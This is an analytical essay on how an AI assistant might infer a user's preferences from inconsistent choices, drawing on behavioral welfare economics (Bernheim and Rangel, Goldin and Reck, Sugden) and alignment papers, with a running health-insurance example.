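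A framing is part of the choice situation, while a cognitive state belongs to the person and can last long after the conversation. If an AI tells Bob a fact and he changes his mind, his cognitive state has changed, but Bernheim and Rangel would say that his options have changed, because they define options by the information available. They also let the analyst leave out choices that come from confusion. But Carroll and colleagues count every state that some policy could bring about, so even a state that only manipulation would produce can block a policy. Framings and cognitive states overlap when a framing has a lasting effect, for example if the user is still afraid of hospital bills a week after reading about them.

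Later work has tried to govern influence instead of avoiding it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes conditions on how AI systems shape preferences, such as limits on manipulation and a requirement that the person endorse the changes on reflection. It also divides preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals to identity and values. These layers could help the insurance user, who may go back and forth between two plans and still say under every description that they must never lose their home over a medical bill. The assistant could then look for the plan that best protects the home. But framing can also affect reflective endorsement, because the assistant has to ask for it in some words.

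### Leaving things as they are

Doing nothing has advantages when framings conflict. It prevents the sequence of changes that ends in a worse plan, and the assistant can't use it to steer anyone toward a new product. But it lets whoever set the starting point decide the outcome. A user whose employer enrolled them in the lean plan keeps it, though they would have kept the full plan if the employer had chosen that. Inaction is also not always possible, since a user without insurance who misses Friday's deadline remains uninsured.

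Favoring the status quo may also hold people back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models AI systems that anchor people to their past preferences. In the model, stronger anchoring lowers the population's overall utility, though an AI that quickly updates its picture of the user may offset some of the harm. The paper also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's point that some experiences change what people value and can't be fully imagined beforehand. An assistant that always preserves the user's present arrangements may keep them from such experiences. This risk matters more for a career or a move abroad than for an insurance plan.

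### What it costs to make someone choose

The assistant could instead refuse to act until the user decides. Whether this helps the user depends on how burdensome deciding is, and people's behavior is a poor guide to that. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies this problem for a planner who sets defaults. As in the basic pension model, a person leaves the default only if the gain outweighs γ, the burden they act as if they face. Only a share π of γ affects their welfare. The rest reflects mistakes, such as overestimating how long a form will take.

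Suppose the best plan is worth $300 a year more to a user than their current plan, but the user acts as if changing plans cost $500, and so does nothing. The user behaves this way whether π is 0.1 or 0.9. If π is 0.1, the real cost is $50, and forcing a choice leaves the user $250 better off. If π is 0.9, the real cost is $450, and forcing a choice leaves the user $150 worse off.

Goldin and Reck prove that forcing people to choose is the best policy if π is low enough for everyone, and the worst if π is high enough. The right policy therefore depends on why people keep the default. π is 1 if choosing really takes effort, and 0 if people are simply biased toward the status quo. If they give too little weight to the future, π equals the reduced weight they give it.

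Goldin and Reck apply this to pension data from one firm. If the real cost of opting out is less than 8 percent of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee, the firm should make employees choose a contribution rate. Above that threshold, it should set the default that the fewest employees leave, which at this firm is the rate that earns the largest employer match. Bernheim and colleagues had found that the best default hardly depends on the explanation of employees' behavior. In Goldin and Reck's analysis, this holds only if the firm can't make employees choose. The 8 percent threshold also assumes that employees who make a choice choose well. If employees would choose to save too little, a high default becomes more attractive.

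An assistant can fill in the forms, so the user only has to think. That is worth half an hour of the user's time when the plans differ by $3,600 a year, but not when the choice is between two brands of printer paper. An assistant that stopped to ask about every unranked pair would soon become tiresome.

### Showing people their own conflicts

The assistant could show the user both descriptions, point out that they lead to different answers, and ask again. Several experiments have examined what people do when they see that their choices conflict.

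Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Students saw the same choice in different forms, for example as a gamble whose prize is another gamble and as a single gamble with the combined probabilities. When a student answered two forms differently, the researchers showed both answers on one screen, asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both, and let the student change either answer, both or neither. They also did this for pairs of answers that already agreed, to measure how often people revise simply because someone asks.

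Of the students, 237 took part in a second session two to four weeks later. They revised their answers 46.0 percent of the time when the answers conflicted and 1.9 percent of the time when the answers agreed. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. The one kind that did not decline concerned whether something that could have happened but didn't should affect a choice. The overall decline is encouraging for an assistant, because many of the conflicts were framing effects that the students wanted to correct. But the researchers acknowledge that showing people their inconsistencies may suggest that they ought to remove them.

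Before pointing out any inconsistencies, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people whether they would like certain rules to make choices for them, such as the rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Around 85 percent accepted each sensible rule, and only about 10 percent accepted its opposite, so people weren't just agreeing to everything. Yet those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When shown a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

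A reanalysis narrows this result. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) tested, for each of the six rules, whether people were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence for only two. One is the rule about A, B and C, and the other is that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. They confirmed the second effect in a new experiment with 451 people, although it was smaller. They found no such evidence for the rule that someone who chooses x over y once should always do so, which is the closest of the six to what an assistant looks for in its user's choices.

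Bayle and colleagues also revisited an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck that tested another of the rules. People changed 31 percent of the conflicting choices to fit that rule, and 31 percent to fit its opposite. Some may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. An assistant that tells a user their answers conflict could easily get the same compliance.

Bayle and colleagues suspect that many people leave a conflict unresolved because some rules are so complicated that people can't see they have broken them, even after an explanation. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses another possibility, that people see the violation, think it reasonable and keep it on purpose. If the insurance user says, "I know, and I still feel differently each time," the assistant knows that the user sees the conflict, but it still has no ranking of the options.

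If the user does settle on a plan, that answer is only one more choice to count, so the assistant still needs a reason to discard one of the earlier ones. The user might say, for example, that they picked the lean plan because they had forgotten what a hospital stay costs. Without a reason like that, the new answer may depend on which description appeared first. The assistant could show the descriptions in the other order a week later and see whether the answer changes.

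### Choosing by regret or by weights

If the user is still undecided and wants the assistant to choose, the assistant needs a method. Suppose it can estimate how much each plan is worth to the user under each of the three framings, in dollars a month after subtracting the premium.

| Plan | Opening with illness | Opening with a quiet year | Table from most cover to least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 70 | 100 |
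| Lean | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The regret of a plan under a framing is how far it falls short of the best plan under that framing. The full plan's regret is never more than 30, while the lean plan's reaches 60 and the middle plan's reaches 80. An assistant that minimizes worst-case regret would choose the full plan.

An alternative is to give each framing a weight and add up the weighted values. With equal weights, the full plan scores 90, the lean plan about 63 and the middle plan about 37. If the other two framings share the remaining weight equally, the lean plan wins only when the quiet-year framing has more than about 65 percent of the weight. It is useful to tell the user this threshold, because they may not know the exact weights but still be sure that no single framing deserves two thirds. Neither method can recommend the middle plan while the full plan is available,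 since the full plan is worth more under every framing.

Both methods compare the strength of the user's reactions across framings, so a more emotional description counts for more, whether or not it is a better one. This makes the methods easy to manipulate. Suppose the quiet-year description emphasized the vacations that the savings would pay for, so that the user valued the lean plan at 200 instead of 100. The full plan's worst regret would rise to 130 and the lean plan's would still be 60, so the recommendation would switch to the lean plan.

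Regret also depends on which other plans are available. Suppose there is a fourth plan that pays a bonus after a healthy year, and the user values it at 170 when the description opens with a quiet year and at 0 otherwise. The full plan's worst regret becomes 100 and the lean plan's becomes 70, so the assistant now recommends the lean plan, even though neither plan has changed.

Any set of weights needs a justification. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, with a weight for each. An AI that learns only from past behavior gives the future selves no weight. Keswani and colleagues suggest that changing the weights could be appropriate if someone's views have changed for good reasons, and that methods for handling noise suit people whose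 answers merely fluctuate. Framings don't have a natural order like past and future selves, so it is harder to justify giving one more weight than another. On the forum LessWrong, niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* addresses the general problem of turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones. By Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2, any such repair has to overrule at least one of the insurance user's choices.

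### Tossing a coin

Choosing between the plans at random can give a lower worst-case expected regret than either plan alone. If the assistant picks the full plan with probability two thirds and the lean plan with probability one third, its expected regret is 20 under the illness framing, 20 under the quiet-year framing and about 17 under the table. The highest of these is 20, compared with 30 for the full plan. But these figures apply only before the draw. One time in three, the user ends up with the lean plan and a possible regret of 60.

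In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) asks when an arbitrary choice is acceptable. Wang defines a hard choice as one in which neither option is better and yet they aren't equally good. A standard test is to improve one option slightly. If the options were equal, the improved one should now be better, and if it isn't, they are incommensurable. Wang thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even though that choice may be hard in this sense. A coin toss seems unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother.

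Wang argues that AI agents, as currently designed, can't recognize hard choices. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum always reaches a verdict, because scoring options on a single scale treats any two as comparable. An agent that only discards options that are worse on some objective and better on none can't tell whether the remaining options are equal, incommensurable, or ranked in some way that a person would see at once. P* has the same gap. It can leave two plans unranked because they are nearly equal, because they are incommensurable, or because one framing confused the user.

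The assistant can use the small-improvement test to learn how much is at stake. It could suppose the full plan were $5 a month cheaper, then predict or ask what the user would choose under each framing. If the user now takes the full plan under every framing, the options were nearly tied, and the user would lose very little by tossing a coin. If the framings still disagree after a discount of $100 a month, something important to the user is in conflict, and leaving the choice to chance would be hard to defend.

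Wang thinks people often resolve hard choices by deliberating until they form a new preference, without learning any new facts. An AI agent can only pick, unless its designers let it revise its own objectives, and Wang finds the trade-offs of allowing this unclear. An assistant that serves one person can leave the deliberating to that person. It can save the user's current position, put the decision off if the deadline allows, and bring it up again when there is time to talk it through.

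If the assistant does toss a coin, it should toss it once and keep to the result. A new toss at every renewal would move the user between plans, with a fee for each switch, and if the list of plans changed, the user could end up with a plan that ranks below one they had before. The assistant should also record that it picked the plan at random, so that it doesn't later count the result as the user's choice.

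## Whether stable choices show what is good for a person

Suppose an assistant tests its user fairly, and the user picks the full plan over the middle plan under every framing. The assistant can then say, "You always choose the full plan." Saying that the full plan is better for the user is a further claim.

In a 2008 lecture, Bernheim defends the step from stable choices to what is good for a person. If someone consistently chooses A over B, and nobody can get them to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing them, he thinks we can safely conclude that they are better off with A. He admits that people can contrive counterexamples, that the presumption rests largely on introspection, and that it is hard to check directly. He also mentions two defenses that don't require each choice to be good for the chooser. A society that respects choices may serve its members better than one whose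 officials second-guess them. Or people may have a right to decide for themselves, as the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held. If an assistant relies on this right, the counterexamples don't undermine its reason for deferring, but it can tell users only what they would choose, not what is best for them.

### The same mistake under every framing

In one of Bernheim's examples, a woman named Norma chooses between two closed boxes. The red box holds apples and the yellow box holds pears, but she misremembers the yellow one as holding bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she picks the yellow box, though she would pick the red one if she looked inside again. An assistant could list the boxes in either order, or start with the color or the size, and she would still pick the yellow box. Testing her choice across framings would reveal her mistake only if the wordings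 state what is in the boxes.

Bernheim finds no fault with Norma's judgment about fruit, which she cares about for its own sake, but thinks she misjudges the boxes, which are only a means to the fruit. He would therefore set her choice aside. But this requires someone to know what is in the boxes. In many other cases nobody knows the relevant fact, because the mistake is about how something will feel. For example, Bernheim mentions that people may systematically misjudge how they will feel about long commutes and so choose badly where to live. A user who makes this mistake may pick the larger house an hour from work however the assistant describes the options. Goldin and Reck accept that their method, which assumes that consistent choosers choose well, fails in such cases.

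Preferences can also adapt to hardship and limited options, an argument that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A user who grew up in a family that could never afford a doctor might pick the health insurance plan with the least cover under every framing and answer every question about the deductible correctly. The assistant would find no false belief to correct and no confused choice to exclude, even though the user's preference may be an adaptation to hardship.

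Bernheim's principles would require him to respect this choice. He argues that no economic research has shown that people like some things too much and others too little, and that an analyst who overrules an informed person is only expressing a different opinion about what makes a good life. This is a good warning to officials who think they know what poor people ought to want. But the user might come to share the analyst's opinion after a few years of being able to see a doctor. More information now wouldn't settle the matter, because the change would come from living differently rather than from learning a new fact.

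### A plan the user never looks at

In Salant and Rubinstein's model of limited attention, people consider the first few options on a list. In that model, P* sometimes left a better plan and a worse one unranked, but it never ranked the worse plan higher. With other patterns of attention, it can.

Suppose a new user can choose between the full plan, the lean plan and a plan from a small cooperative. After premiums, the cooperative plan would be worth $120 a month to this user, the full plan $90 and the lean plan $40. The user has never heard of the cooperative and opens its page only when the full plan is not on the list.

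| Plans on offer | Plans the user looks at | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full, lean and cooperative | Full and lean | Full |
| Full and cooperative | Full | Full |
| Lean and cooperative | Lean and cooperative | Cooperative |
| Full and lean | Full and lean | Full |

If this pattern holds under every framing the assistant tries, the user never picks the cooperative plan when the full plan is available, so P* ranks the full plan above the cooperative plan, and both above the lean plan. This ranking is complete and has no conflicts, but it puts the wrong plan first, which costs the user $30 a month. Ordinary revealed preference gives the same ranking, because the choices are consistent.

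Testing more framings would help only if one of them led the user to open the cooperative's page. Bernheim would exclude a choice made without looking at one of the plans, but the analyst has to suspect a problem first, and consistent choices give no reason to suspect one. An assistant should therefore ask its comprehension questions about the plans the user always rejects as well as the ones the user picks.

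### Working back from a theory of how people choose

Some economists would start from how people choose. Rubinstein and Salant assume that a person has underlying preferences and that some mental process distorts them. The analyst makes a conjecture about the process and works out which preferences could have produced the observed behavior.

In one of their examples, someone chooses from options *a*, *b* and *c*, always listed in alphabetical order. The person's choices follow the ranking *c*, *a*, *b* on Mondays and *a*, *c*, *b* on Fridays. P* ranks *a* and *c* above *b* but does not rank *a* against *c*. Now suppose the person is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Mondays the person passes over *a* to take *c*, so *a* is not good enough that day, and *c* must be better. Offered only *a* and *b* on a Monday, the person takes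 *a*. Since *a* is not good enough, the person must have taken it because it is better than *b*. The underlying ranking is therefore *c*, *a*, *b*. On Fridays the person's standards are lower, and the person takes *a* because it comes first.

The data can also refute the conjecture that the person could not go back and had to settle for the last option seen when none was good enough. If that were true, the person would have taken *b* when choosing between *a* and *b* on a Monday, but the person took *a*.

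Rubinstein and Salant also discuss theories in which a person notices only some of the options and picks the best of those. In one such theory, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay assume that removing an option the person had not considered doesn't change which other options the person considers. Suppose a user picks the full plan from three plans, but picks the lean plan once the insurer withdraws the middle one. The withdrawal changed the choice, so the user must have considered the middle plan. Because the user still chose the full plan when the middle one was available, the user prefers the full plan to the middle one.

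This inference depends on a change in the user's choice. In the cooperative example, removing a plan that the user didn't pick never changes the choice, so the theory lets us infer nothing about that user's preferences. Inferring nothing is better than ranking the full plan first, as P* does, but it doesn't support recommending the cooperative plan.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, make the general case for basing welfare judgments on a model of how people choose, and discuss some of the problems with doing so. One problem is that even a correct model may not reveal what a person prefers. A satisficer who finds all three insurance plans good enough takes the first one listed, no matter which of the six possible ways they rank the plans. Goldin and Reck cite Benkert and Netzer for the general point that a fully specified model of behavior is sometimes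 not enough to recover a person's preferences.

### Which theory to believe

Bernheim replies that several theories usually survive the evidence and disagree about what is good for the person. He illustrates this with imaginary economists who agree on exactly how people choose. Each option *x* has two scores, *s*(*x*) and *u*(*x*). People discard the options whose *u* is below some threshold and choose the remaining one with the highest *s*.

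Suppose the full plan has an *s* of 9 and a *u* of 5, the lean plan has an *s* of 4 and a *u* of 8, and the threshold is 3. People take the full plan. Norman thinks *u* measures how good a plan is for them and *s* how much it stands out, so he concludes that the lean plan would be better for them. Norma thinks the reverse, so she concludes that people got the plan they like best. Their daughter Felicity thinks people have two sets of preferences and struggle to reconcile them. Observing more choices can't settle the disagreement, because all three predict the same choices. The family could ask people how happy they are, but Bernheim expects reported happiness to rise with both scores, because attractive options tend to stand out.

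Bernheim finds the same problem in a standard model of impatience. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to today's benefits and a weight of ½ to tomorrow's and to the next day's. One reading is that the person really values all three days equally, with weights of 1, 1 and 1, but is too attracted to the present. Another is that the true weights are 1, ½ and ¼, and anxiety about the distant future inflates the last one. The person should save more for the third day than they do if the first reading is right, and less if the second is. Many economists assume the first, and Bernheim wonders whether they do so because they work very hard themselves and believe everyone should be more like them.

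Bernheim's objection is strongest against broad theories of the mind. An assistant may have narrower evidence that needs much less theory. If its records show that the user has never opened the cooperative's page, it knows the user never compared the plans, and Bernheim and his critics would both discount the choice. When the evidence is weaker, a theorist with a model will make a best guess about what the person prefers, while Bernheim prefers to accept ambiguity. But when a mistake is stable, his rule unambiguously ranks the mistaken choice first until someone finds evidence against it.

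### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

Other critics deny that there is always a hidden preference to recover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. They argue that this approach, which they call preference purification, assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, and that errors come from the shell.

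Infante and colleagues test the assumption with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer, takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows everything the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he still feels Joe's inclination toward whichever is at the front, and they see no principle of reasoning that he breaks by following it. If rationality required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up the missing part, and an invented preference would hardly be one that Joe had all along.

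The statistician Leonard Savage once made a pair of choices that his own theory of rational choice forbids. He chose $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also chose a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million over an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Savage then redescribed all four gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets. In each pair, the two gambles paid the same on 89 of the tickets, so only the other 11 could matter, and on those 11 the two decisions were identical. He concluded that his first reaction had been wrong. He may have uncovered his real preference, or he may have chosen a description that produced the preference his theory required.

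Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to preference purification, since it removes choices made with impaired reasoning. But they also note that it can leave options unranked, which matters a lot to their argument. Economists who expect a complete ranking need Joe to have a hidden preference between cake and fruit. P* leaves the two unranked, and Infante and colleagues think SuperReasoner does too. Bernheim says his framework works even if true preferences don't exist, and has since called such preferences fictions.

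A second argument in their paper is harder for him to answer. They cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who pointed out that Joe may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different things. If so, Joe is inconsistent only to a theorist who has decided that they are the same. Bernheim and Rangel treat them as the same so that a planner can learn from choices, but that reason depends on the planner's needs, not on how Joe sees the counter.

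Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* proposes judging people's situations by their opportunities instead. On this view, a person gains whenever they get a strictly larger set of options, whatever they then choose. An assistant that followed this principle would keep the middle plan on the list, even though its user would never pick it when the full plan is available, and it wouldn't need to probe anyone's preferences. But the principle can't rank a list that contains only the full plan against one that contains only the lean plan, since neither list includes the other. It also doesn't determine which plan the assistant should describe first. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of the opportunity approach.

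### Asking people how well they are doing

If stable choices can be wrong, an assistant might instead ask the user how satisfied they are and recommend whatever scores highest. Bernheim's first objection to replacing choices with such reports is that people weigh things differently when they answer a question than when they make a decision. For example, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, then takes the soda because she has to drive home. Her answer about happiness didn't take the drive into account.

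People may also be reluctant to report unhappiness. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but people often gave low ratings to their happiness at some earlier time.

A third objection is that nobody knows what the numbers mean. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim suspects they have adjusted the scale to their new circumstances. He gives a simple formula in which a person reports *m* + *u* − *ū*, where *m* is the middle of the scale, *u* is the person's well-being and *ū* is the level they expect in their circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone whose well-being is 2 and who expects 2 reports 4. If both rise to 6, the person still reports 4, so an assistant that relied on these reports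 would miss the improvement.

These are good reasons not to let satisfaction scores overrule choices in general. But Bernheim allows a more limited use, treating reported well-being as evidence of what people would choose if they understood the consequences. If people with long commutes report much lower well-being than they expected, that may show what a better-informed person would have chosen. An assistant could tell the user about these reports before the user buys the house. The user might still buy it, but would know the relevant fact when choosing. Telling the user is the most direct way to correct a stable mistake about how something will feel, although the reports still have the problems with the scale.

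### What an AI assistant should answer to

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to making preferences the target of alignment at all. A preference shows only that someone ranks one thing above another, not why, and without the reasons a system will have trouble predicting which new options the person would endorse. The paper suggests modeling a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate values, such as health or beauty. They then weigh those values against each other where they can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally act on the result.

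P* starts from the last stage, so it leaves out the reasons for a choice. Two users may both choose the full plan under every framing, one because they fear debt and the other because their doctor accepts only that plan, and P* is the same for both. If the doctor retires, the second user no longer has that reason, but the record of stable choices looks as reliable as before. An assistant that knew each user's reasons would know to ask the second user again.

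The paper's alternative is to align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, and it doesn't apply preferences from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It puts the person's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and takes other people into account.

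For unstable choices, this comes close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, since both leave hard choices unranked. The two differ more over stable choices. A good assistant might ask the user who never expected to see a doctor whether they would like to try a plan with more cover for a year, but P* gives no reason to suggest it. However, the paper leaves the standards for a good assistant to agreement among the people affected. Until they agree, the developer's idea of a good assistant will probably prevail, and that idea may serve the developer's interests. With a record of stable choices, the user can at least show when the assistant has departed from them.

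Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) studied a related question in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee votes for what they judge to be in those people's interest. The researchers had language models simulate people's votes on American policy issues in both roles, with the trustee weighing short-term against long-term interests. On well-understood issues, trustees that gave more weight to the long term came closer to the expert consensus, but on issues without clear agreement, those trustees leaned more toward the model's own default positions.

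The results concern policy votes, and a vote that agrees with experts is not necessarily good for the voter. But they suggest when an assistant could reasonably depart from a user's stable choices. The assistant can be confident that something is wrong if the user always picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical plans. If the user always prefers a cheaper plan that leaves more money to spend, though, the assistant's disagreement may only reflect a default from its training.

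Conitzer and colleagues worry that correcting for bias could give someone cover to remove inconvenient feedback, and this worry applies to both roles. Suppose users complain about an insurer's refusals only when asked soon after a refusal, and praise the insurer at other times. A developer could call the complaints a framing effect and delete them. P* by itself doesn't allow this, because even rare complaints would prevent the assistant from claiming that users unambiguously prefer this insurer. The danger comes from excluding choices before P* is applied, or from a trustee who thinks the complaints don't reflect the users' real interests. In either case, a good safeguard would be to keep the deleted answers where users can see them.

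### When both answers express something the person values

Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. The workers knew the snacks and could predict their own hunger, so they had no good reason to choose differently at different times of day. But this doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the better choice.

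In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira compares two ways of deciding which choices to trust, using the example of a person whose choice between two snacks changes with the context. If an observer trusts only choices that stay the same across contexts, the observer has no view about which snack is better. If the observer instead trusts only choices made after rational deliberation, they need to know how each choice was made, and may then be able to trust one of the two.

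Reasons can't always settle which of two choices to follow, because a person can have good reasons for both. The first insurance user may take the full plan after reading about illness because a hospital bill once ruined their father. The same user may take the lean plan after reading about a quiet year because the savings would let them leave a job they hate. Each description brought to mind something the user cares about, and neither confused them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a more serious example, in which someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

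The rule records these choices only as a conflict, as it would if the user had ticked boxes at random. An assistant that keeps only the ranking loses the most useful facts it learned, which are the father's bill and the user's hatred of the job. With those facts, it could look for a plan that covers catastrophic bills and still leaves enough savings to quit. It would have to ask why the user chose each plan and keep the reasons along with the choices.

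Stability is also a poor measure of how much a choice matters. Many people would pick the same brand of coffee however the options were described, but would waver for months over whether to move home to care for a parent. An assistant that defers only to stable choices will defer to its user about the coffee but treat the decision about the parent as its own to make.
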